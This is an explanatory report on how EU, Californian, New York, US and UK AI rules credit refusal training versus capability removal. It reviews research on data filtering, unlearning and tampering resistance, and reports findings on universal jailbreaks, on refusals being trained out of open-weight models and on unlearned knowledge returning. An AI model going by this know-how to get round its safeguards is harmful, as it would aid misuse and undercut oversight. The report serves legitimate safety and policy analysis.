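# How AI regulations and codes of practice credit refusal training and capability removal

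## Refusal training, capability removal and the ways a rule can credit them

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, some of which covers dangerous subjects, such as how a virus becomes more infectious or how to break into a computer network. A model that has learned enough of this material could help someone cause serious harm. Developers can address this risk within the model in two ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge or skill in place. Capability removal aims to produce a model that lacks the knowledge or skill.

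Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules for the most powerful models, and government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom have published guidance on managing their risks. Anyone who applies these texts has to decide, at least implicitly, how much each method counts. The answer may depend on whether people use the model through a company's servers or download and run it themselves. It can affect whether a developer may release a model and what else they must do first.

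### How the methods work

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a set of experiments on hazardous biology, used fairly small models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. After pretraining, developers use shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, to turn the model into a usable assistant.

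Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people or other models rate its answers and trains it towards the highly rated ones. The training set also needs harmless requests that look like harmful ones, or the model will refuse to answer a nursing student who asks about overdoses. This training happens after the model has learned biology. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, say that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" on top of capabilities that remain underneath.

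Models with refusal training will often comply if an adversary reframes the request or adds text to it, according to NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency. This is usually called a jailbreak. Someone who holds the weights can also tamper with the model, which means altering the weights, usually by further training, so that its built-in safeguards stop working. Developers also have a reason to want a version without refusal training, known as a helpful-only version, because evaluators may use it to find out what the model can do.

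Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues had an existing language model extract a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to be flagged and were kept. In the full pipeline, flagged documents go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous texts from ordinary biology, and only those above a set score are removed. For pretraining, however, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only for one variant of a short final stage of training.

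The looser version of the filter lets more hazardous pages through, while the stricter one removes more harmless biology. The researchers deliberately leaned towards strictness. The classifier added little computation, using under 1% of what went into training the model. Timing matters more, because a developer who discovers a gap in the filter after pretraining has to pretrain again or use another method.

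Unlearning is the obvious candidate because it starts from a finished model. The developer alters the weights so that the model loses specific knowledge and keeps the rest. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues tested alongside filtering, uses two sets of texts, one to retain and one to forget. When the model processes a text from the retain set, training keeps its internal activity (the numbers passing between its layers) close to what it was before. For texts in the forget set, training pushes that activity in an unrelated direction, which scrambles the model's processing of the topic. Unlearning counts as capability removal because of its aim, but experiments have to establish whether a particular technique has erased the knowledge or only made it hard to reach.

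External safeguards operate around the model without changing it. Software scans requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones, staff review suspicious accounts, and the company may check who its customers are before giving them access to sensitive features. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards against misuse into three kinds. System safeguards stop people who have access from eliciting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep people who would misuse the system from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attackers learn.

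### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can run filters, ban users, fix weaknesses when they are discovered or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers can examine it closely, and businesses can adapt it without asking permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". But once developers publish the weights, they can't control how people run the model or recall the copies. They can include a content filter, but users can leave it out. Any remaining protection against a determined misuser has to be in the weights themselves,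 which the misuser can also change.

Hosted and open-weight release are not entirely separate. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and NIST warns that customers could use this to train it on dangerous material or make it refuse less often. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights effectively has an open-weight model. Developers can also host a model first to observe its effects and publish the weights later.

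### The rules and who issued them

Five sets of rules and guidance matter here, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

- The EU AI Act is binding law. Its Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (the Code, for short) is a voluntary way of complying with the Act's duties for the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

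- California's SB 53, or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a binding state law, in force since 1 January 2026.

- New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is a binding state law too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

- NIST AI 800-1, the US guidance on misuse, comes from the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is voluntary, and the version of January 2025 is a second draft for public comment.

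- The UK AI Security Institute's publications are research and recommended practice. The institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the Code's drafting groups remarked in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code.

The EU's Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still comply with the Act, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Signing gives a company an easier way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta announced that it would not sign. Adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose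 AI Models* (2025). From August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission could order providers to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The American penalties are smaller. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation and New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, which could weaken both statutes.

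Both state laws also require a large developer to write and publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then to comply with it. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves it to the developer to define the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous. The state can therefore end up enforcing a company's own choices about what to measure.

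### Four points of credit

A rule credits a safety measure when the measure changes how the rule applies to a model. If the rule covers the model both with and without the measure, puts both versions at the same risk level and allows or forbids their release on the same terms, it gives the measure no credit. A rule can credit a measure that works poorly or give no credit to one that works well.

A rule can first credit refusal training or capability removal when it sets which models it covers, because it imposes no obligations for models outside its scope. Coverage can depend on the amount of computation used in training, as in California and New York, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. It can also depend on what a model is able to do, as in NIST's definition. In that case, credit depends on whether the definition concerns the model as users encounter it or the model without its safeguards.

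A measure can also earn credit by lowering a model's risk level. Most of the schemes sort covered models by danger and attach heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. Under the Code, the developer defines systemic risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and decides in advance what each tier requires. How much credit a measure earns depends on the test conditions. Evaluators might test the product as customers receive it, test the helpful-only version, or go further with elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or extra training to draw out the most a model can do. The more thorough the elicitation, the less a safeguard that merely hides a capability will lower the model's score.

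A rule can also credit a measure by including it in a list of accepted ones. The Code and the NIST draft both list possible mitigations. Being listed may count for a lot if developers must choose from the list, but very little if the entries are only examples. Lists also tend not to set a standard of quality. For example, "filter the training data" covers both the pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues and a crude search for a dozen words.

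An adequacy test requires evidence that the safeguards are good enough for the risk. The result depends heavily on the assumed attacker, since safeguards that stop an amateur using a chat window may fail against a team that can retrain the model. It also depends on who judges the evidence, because a developer, an outside evaluator and a regulator may disagree about what is sufficient.

These points of credit interact. A measure that keeps a model below a dangerous risk level may spare the developer the adequacy test for that level. A developer could also count the same measure twice by testing a model with its refusals switched on, reporting a low risk level, and then citing the refusals as the safeguard that deals with the remaining risk.

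### Model R and Model F

In a hypothetical example, a developer has two models of equal general ability and considers a model dangerous if it scores 50% or higher on a test of hazardous biology.

Model R has refusal training. As shipped, it answers 2% of harmful requests. With its refusals switched off, it scores 70% on the test.

Model F was trained on filtered data and has had no refusal training. It scores 30% on the test, and 60% when the evaluators put the documents that the filter removed into its prompt. The higher score reflects O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

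| | Model R | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Refusal training | Data filtering |
| As shipped | Answers 2% of harmful requests | Scores 30% on the test |
| After elicitation | Scores 70% with refusals off | Scores 60% with the missing documents in its prompt |
| Developer's danger line | 50% on the test | 50% on the test |

The 2% is the share of harmful requests that get an answer, while the 30% is the share of test questions answered correctly, which reflects knowledge. If the test offers four choices per question, as in the WMDP-Bio benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, guessing would score about 25%, so Model F's unaided score would indicate little knowledge. Only the test scores can be compared directly with the 50% line. Model R scores above it once its refusals are off, while Model F scores below it unaided and above it with the documents.

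The elicited scores also require different steps. Someone has to defeat Model R's refusals to get 70% out of it, whereas getting 60% out of Model F requires finding and supplying the right documents, or connecting the model to a search tool that will.

Each model can be hosted or released with open weights. If Model R is hosted, a misuser has to find a jailbreak that also gets past the provider's filters and monitoring. If its weights are open, the misuser can retrain it in private until it stops refusing. If Model F is hosted, the provider can watch for hazardous documents in the prompts and control which search tools the model uses. If its weights are open, nobody monitors the prompts, and the misuser can also try to train the missing biology back into the model. The example doesn't score that last attempt, because experiments would have to determine how much it recovers and at what cost.

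## How well each method holds when outsiders can alter the model

The Model F example left open how much of the missing biology a misuser could train back into an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this on real models. They trained several models of the same design, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They then tried to restore the biology, as a misuser who had downloaded the weights might.

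### Training the biology back in

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The filtered models did no better than chance on another 1,076 questions, scored in a format where the model never sees the options side by side. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions, though by less than unlearning by circuit breaking did. Scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension held up.

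The tampering was further training on scientific papers about hazardous biology. It ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of text, and used 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

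Circuit breaking also soon stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. A company that downloads a model and trains it on its own documents could therefore accidentally remove an unlearning safeguard like circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little money. They expect good training text to be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would take scarcer expertise. As a precaution, they did not release the text their filter removed. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't test how good the text has to be for the tampering to work.

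The researchers tested the weakness that Model F showed when evaluators put the missing documents in its prompt. They used abstracts of biology papers to generate 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking partly make up for each other's weaknesses. No combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the relevant text.

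A model adds little when it only looks up facts, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it. This argument is weaker for models that search and act on what they find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes models that locate DNA sequences in online databases from general instructions that don't name the sequences. This is one step in designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, though the models still struggled to complete a whole design. When a provider hosts a filtered model, the model's ability to use outside information can be useful, because the provider could connect it to sensitive databases only for customers it trusts.

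### How much a filter takes out

Other filters have removed far less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and one on data without harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because it removed a third of the margin above chance. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, though, and a larger model would have had more for the filter to remove. Standard tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop.

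Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers for their filter and found that a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, was best at sorting test documents. But when they added it as a second stage, the trained model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents they used to grade the classifiers differ from real training pages. An auditor who wants to know what a filter achieved therefore has to test the finished model, because the classifier's accuracy can be misleading. They left resistance to further training for future work, so their result provides little evidence about open-weight release.

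### Unlearned knowledge tends to return

Unlearning has held up poorly when outsiders can train the model further. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of further training restored nearly all of the hazardous-biology score, and none of the tested methods, including the paper's own K-FADE, prevented this. Training on Wikipedia text was enough to reverse the earlier methods. K-FADE was more resistant to Wikipedia text, but training on related biology text reversed it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, also reports that training on harmless data can reverse unlearning, and more so when it overlaps with the data used for unlearning.

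Unlearned models may recover forgotten knowledge because unlearning didn't fully remove it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion weights that, after unlearning, answered none of the questions about the forgotten material correctly. When it was retrained on a small part of that material, it also recovered a substantial share of the rest. The retraining data didn't contain those answers, so the model must have kept them in some form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even when the further training is harmless. Such training should bring nothing back in a model that never saw the material. This difference is the main reason to treat filtering training data and unlearning separately.

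Some newer methods hold up better. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) compares methods on a test where guessing scores about 35%. Most of them pushed accuracy below 40%, but it rose past 45% after one round of retraining and reached about 50% after five. The paper's own method stayed below 40% throughout. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that its technique consistently reduces relearning among models that had forgotten equally well before the attack. In both cases, the method's developers chose the attacks used to test it, and people with other aims may try harder ones.

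Unlearning is more useful to a provider that keeps the weights, because the provider can repeat it if needed but can't do so for copies that others have downloaded. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that if a customer trains a hosted model through the provider's interface and some hazardous knowledge returns, the provider can apply the unlearning again with little compute.

The UK AI Security Institute says basic techniques remove refusals from open-weight models with few resources. Its researchers consider curating the training data one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of these models.

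### Finer filters and removable parts

Discarding whole documents can remove useful text, such as a page about growing vegetables that mentions *E. coli* in one sentence. It can also miss a few hazardous lines in a document that looks harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. The models they could train were too small to do anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

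Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with a thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Larger models also needed less tampering, relative to the computation spent on pretraining, to catch up with an unfiltered model. This relative amount fell faster with model size after unlearning than after filtering.

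Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. Some earlier work had suggested that a model needs to know a subject to recognise and decline requests about it. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training in one model, at least if the filter is precise enough.

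Filters also miss some unwanted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as that subject could adjust only the reserved part, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method works even when the labels are patchy, because unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change the reserved part as well. In a test on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, a model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers zeroed the reserved part, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which slowed its training on general knowledge by 6%.

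Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, and tested models of up to 5 billion weights. Switching modules on or off gave them five versions of the model from one training run, and each version performed much like a model trained on filtered data. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the modules did better than filtering at limiting knowledge of the unwanted subjects. The modular model scored 0.60 on those subjects and the filtered model scored 0.85, on a scale where a model trained normally on all the data scores 1.

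A developer could use such modules to give vetted laboratories a version with virology capability and publish the weights of a version without it. The removal withstood further training on roughly half a million tokens about as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues chose that amount to represent an adversary with limited means, and they expect a stronger one to recover some of the capability.

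### Why the measurements disagree

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) is the largest challenge to the case for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then measured how much further training on medical papers the model needed to match an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion weights needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Filtering by token raised that to 230,000. When they also trained the model, at regular intervals during pretraining, to predict some of the removed text badly, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as when they only removed the text.

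The studies that compare filtering with unlearning give quite different pictures of its advantage:

| Study | Model size (weights) | Subject removed | Tampering that document filtering withstood | Tampering that unlearning withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | At least 305 million tokens | Less than a tenth as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million tokens |
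| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 times as much as unlearning | Reference for the comparison |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens, on top of filtering |

Much of the gap between the first row and the others probably comes from differences in the tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about hazardous biology. The other three tests measured how well it predicted text on the subject, and stopped when it matched the unfiltered model. Predicting medical text depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model picks up quickly, while answering a question about a particular virus requires knowing the specific fact. The subject matters too, because medicine is broad and overlaps with the biology that the researchers kept in the training data, so a filtered model has a good deal to build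 on.

The studies also differ in attack strength. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, gave their adversary the training settings that reached the target soonest. A figure such as "withstands 300 million tokens" therefore describes one model under one attack, which is too narrow a basis for a rule about filtering in general.

These models are also tiny by commercial standards. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 6.9-billion-weight model took around 2 × 10^22 operations, thousands of times fewer than the 10^26 at which the California and New York laws begin to apply. Roland and colleagues found that filtering removed more capability and resisted alteration better as their models grew to 5 billion weights, but they say they haven't checked whether this continues in frontier models.

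Researchers have improved some worrying abilities of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, by training it on viral genomes that had been left out of its original training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is hard to say how much the filter had achieved. To measure the effect of filtering directly, that study trained protein models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering.

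### Facts and skills

Filtering has worked best on factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts, such as which mutations appeared in a laboratory strain of a virus, come from a small number of documents. Without those documents, a model has few other ways to learn the facts. They contrast facts with propensities, which are general tendencies such as producing toxic text or going along with a harmful request. A model can produce toxic text without special knowledge, and models that other teams trained on data filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to provoke into it than unfiltered ones.

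Offensive hacking draws on some specific knowledge, but much of it consists of reading code, noticing where a program mishandles its input, writing scripts and trying again when something fails. Programmers do the same things when they fix bugs. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would also remove much of what makes a model useful for writing software, and a looser one would leave most of the skill in place. Roland and colleagues describe this kind of entanglement as a limit on every method of capability removal, and say that cleanly separating the capabilities may sometimes be impossible.

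Their cybersecurity module doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted other research papers. The model could do badly on that measure and still be good at breaking into a computer. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest how much general ability contributes to hacking. The Institute raised one model's success rate on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points by improving its instructions and the tools around it, without changing the model.

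Filtering may become less effective against biological risks, because a strong enough model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has kept. Experiments on models of this size can't show whether it would. For now, a developer who wants to sell a good programming assistant can't expect filtering to reduce the risk of hacking much, so it has to rely mainly on refusals and external safeguards for that risk.

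### Refusals backed by external safeguards

Those defences have become harder to beat on some hosted models. The UK AI Security Institute asked its experts to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many harmful requests, for each of two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse. The experts broke the first system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, roughly forty times the effort, and required a new attack. The attacks got the two systems to comply with 98% and 89% of harmful requests respectively. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

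The comparison covers two systems and one subject, biology, which is among the most heavily defended. For one model, the experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for harmful biology requests and ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. The time needed also differed about tenfold between two recent models from different companies on the same kind of request.

Refusal training doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the companies had also added monitoring that runs alongside the model and put more work into finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. The institute's comparison of hosted and open-weight systems gives some idea of how much that extra protection contributes. A universal jailbreak took five hours on a well-defended hosted model and 20 minutes on an open-weight one, where attackers can leave that protection out. These were different models, however,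 so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Safeguards also did not improve simply because models became more capable. In a public competition to attack AI agents, general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concludes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much a company invests in building and testing it. This makes safeguards on hosted models hard to judge from outside, because two models with the same scores on capability tests may take very different amounts of effort to break.

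External safeguards also show some results in everyday use. By Anthropic's own account, its classifier for dangerous nuclear content in conversations with its models caught prompts from the company's testers, who didn't know it was running. The company says the classifier also flagged some harmless discussions of current events, which a second tool correctly cleared by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

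The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces them even for the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak becomes a less useful measure of protection.

The institute values strong safeguards mainly because they give governments and businesses time to prepare. Once a leading system has a dangerous ability, it becomes cheaper each year for others to build systems with the same ability, some of which will have weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the most widely used systems can delay when the ability becomes easy to get. In December 2025 the institute, citing outside estimates, said the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best hosted ones. Unless open-weight developers remove the ability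 before release, the safeguards on a hosted model may delay access by little more than that.

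## How the EU Code of Practice sets a model's risk level

A developer that offers a powerful model in the EU must first determine whether the model belongs to the class with the heaviest duties under the AI Act. If it does, a developer that follows the Code then assigns the model to systemic risk tiers, which determine how much protection it needs. Refusal training has almost no effect on the classification or the tier. Capability removal can lower the tier if the removal holds up under rigorous testing.

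### Which models the Act covers

The Act's heaviest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

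High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this standard rises as the best models improve. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

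Computation only approximates capability, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* acknowledges. Safety work also can't change this measure. Refusal training and unlearning don't reduce the computation already used to train a model, and filtering the data changes what the model reads far more than how much computation the training needs.

A provider whose model will pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, which can be before training ends. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to argue at the same time that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat two versions of that argument very differently.

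The provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. It bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The European Commission strongly advises adding other information relevant to capability, including "data curation and processing techniques", so a provider could cite a data filter as supporting evidence. The Commission doesn't accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for leaving a model with these capabilities out of the systemic-risk class. The provider can only count them later, towards its duty to reduce the risk.

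Refusal training is a mitigation in this sense, so it doesn't count when deciding whether a model is covered. The guidelines are less clear about a model from which the developer has removed one dangerous capability. Suppose a model matches the most advanced models at programming, mathematics and reasoning, but its developer filtered virology out of the training data. The developer probably couldn't argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, because it would still match them in most respects. If the developer argued instead that the filtering had dealt with the danger, the Commission could treat the filtering as a mitigation, since the Code lists it as one.

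The filter would also leave other risks untouched, because removing virology addresses only part of one of the four that signatories must always examine. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

Removal could matter more for a model that is just over the threshold of 10^25 training operations and well behind the leading models in general capability. Such models are becoming more common. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to raising it. The Code's chairs had drafted it on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Even then, the case to the Commission would rest mainly on the model's general weakness,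 with the filter as supporting evidence.

A provider keeps its duties while the Commission considers its challenge. An exempted provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind its exemption change substantially. For example, a developer whose exemption relied on filtering virology out of the training data might have to do so if it later trained the model on virology for a customer.

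The Commission can also designate models below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces its criteria, which begin with a model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its data set and the computation used to train it. A smaller model may qualify because of its reach or the tools around it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are far from meeting these criteria. Training them took about 1/500 of the threshold computation, which is also less than the 10^23 floating-point operations at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

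### How developers define the tiers

Signatories carry out a full assessment at least once before they put a covered model on the market. Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's text of the Code divides this assessment into four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The decision about acceptability is based on the tiers. Measure 4.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires developers to define tiers "in terms of model capabilities", make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that they must always examine.

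Each risk has its own tier, so a successful biology filter could lower a model's biological tier without changing its cyber tier.

Measure 4.1 might also seem to let refusal training affect a model's risk tier, because tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities", along with risk estimates and other suitable metrics. The Code's examples of propensities include using capabilities in harmful ways and disregarding the law. Willingness to answer a dangerous question is also a propensity, and refusal training changes it.

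A developer could therefore define a tier that a model reaches only if it scores at least 50% on hazardous biology and also answers more than a tenth of harmful requests. Model R answers 2% as shipped, so it would stay below this tier whatever its biology score. Measure 4.1 doesn't plainly forbid such a definition. However, the Code's glossary makes it much less useful, because in risk assessment "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including versions with few or no safeguards. With its refusals switched off, Model R would presumably answer most harmful requests and reach the tier. The developer would also have to explain to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, why the definition keeps the risk acceptable.

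### What evaluators must try

The tests that place a model in a tier must use elicitation that is at least state of the art. Appendix 3.2 of the Code lists better prompts, more computing time for each answer, added tools and further training as examples. It also requires evaluators to match, at a minimum, the elicitation that misusers in the relevant risk scenario could manage and the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model, including any tools it will have there.

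How hard evaluators have to try depends on the misuser in the scenario. Publishing a model's weights raises the minimum effort the tests require, even if the model is unchanged, because everyone who downloads it can try to train it further.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators must have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". They must also have enough engineering support to find and fix "software bugs or model refusals" that could make the capability estimate artificially low. The Code therefore treats a refusal, like a bug, as a fault in the test when measuring capability. It treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most of these evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model on the same terms, unless the developer has looked early and found nobody qualified, or the model qualifies for an exemption.

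The words "if it exists" leave a small gap, since a developer might never build a helpful-only version. In that case, evaluators can usually test the model as it was before refusal training, or train the refusals away. Appendix 3.2 requires the second method if the misusers in the scenario could do it themselves.

Data filtering is different because evaluators can't switch it off. If they remove every safeguard added after pretraining, the model still lacks the filtered knowledge. They can supply documents or train the model on the subject, but no version trained on the missing material exists unless the developer made one for comparison.

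Unlearning falls between the two. The version of the model from just before unlearning still has the capability. On a plain reading of Appendix 3.4, that is the version with the fewest safeguards, and evaluators should have access to it. The European Commission's guidelines support this reading, because they treat everything a provider does to a model after pretraining starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could reply that it had deleted the earlier version, or that a copy stored securely on its own servers adds little risk. The Code doesn't settle whether the earlier version counts. If it does, unlearning is no better than refusal training at lowering a model's risk tier, even when it removes the capability.

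The modular models of Roland and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. Versions with and without the virology module belong to one model, and under the Code's glossary the developer would assess them together, so the more capable version would presumably set the tier. Leaving the module out of the public version would then count as a safeguard, as refusals do.

### What the developer must report

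The developer must explain its risk assessment to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.3(1)(d) requires the report to compare the risk "with safety and security mitigations implemented" with the risk when the model is "fully elicited". The gap between the two will be large for a model that depends on refusals, and the AI Office can see how much of the claimed safety would be lost if the refusals failed. The gap should be smaller for a well-filtered model.

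This largely prevents a developer from counting refusals twice, first to report a low risk level and then as a safeguard. A developer that did this would breach Appendix 3.4 during testing and would have no accurate figure for the fully elicited side of the comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of Measure 7.3 also requires developers to explain how they elicited the model's capabilities and to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks. The samples can help show why a model scored low, because a model that tries to answer and gets the virology wrong produces quite different text from one that declines.

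The comparison of risk with and without safeguards can be imprecise because Measure 3.4 lets developers express risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm, in words such as "moderate" or "critical". If a developer reported "low" risk with safeguards and "moderate" risk without them, a reader would struggle to tell how much the refusals had changed the estimate. The report must also include the test scores, so the AI Office can check the words against them.

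### Models R and F at the tier step

Suppose the developer of Models R and F signs the Code and makes its danger line a risk tier, which a model reaches by scoring 50% or more on the hazardous biology test.

| Test condition | Model R (refusal training) | Model F (filtered data) |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | Answers 2% of harmful requests | Scores 30%, below the tier |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Scores 70%, in the tier | Scores 30%, below the tier |
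| With the missing documents supplied | Not needed to settle the tier | Scores 60%, in the tier |

Model R is easy to classify. The tier depends on what the model can do, while its 2% score shows how it behaves as a product. Evaluators therefore test the helpful-only version, which scores 70%, and put Model R in the tier. Better refusals wouldn't change this, even if they cut the 2% to zero. They would count at the next step, when the developer has to show that its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

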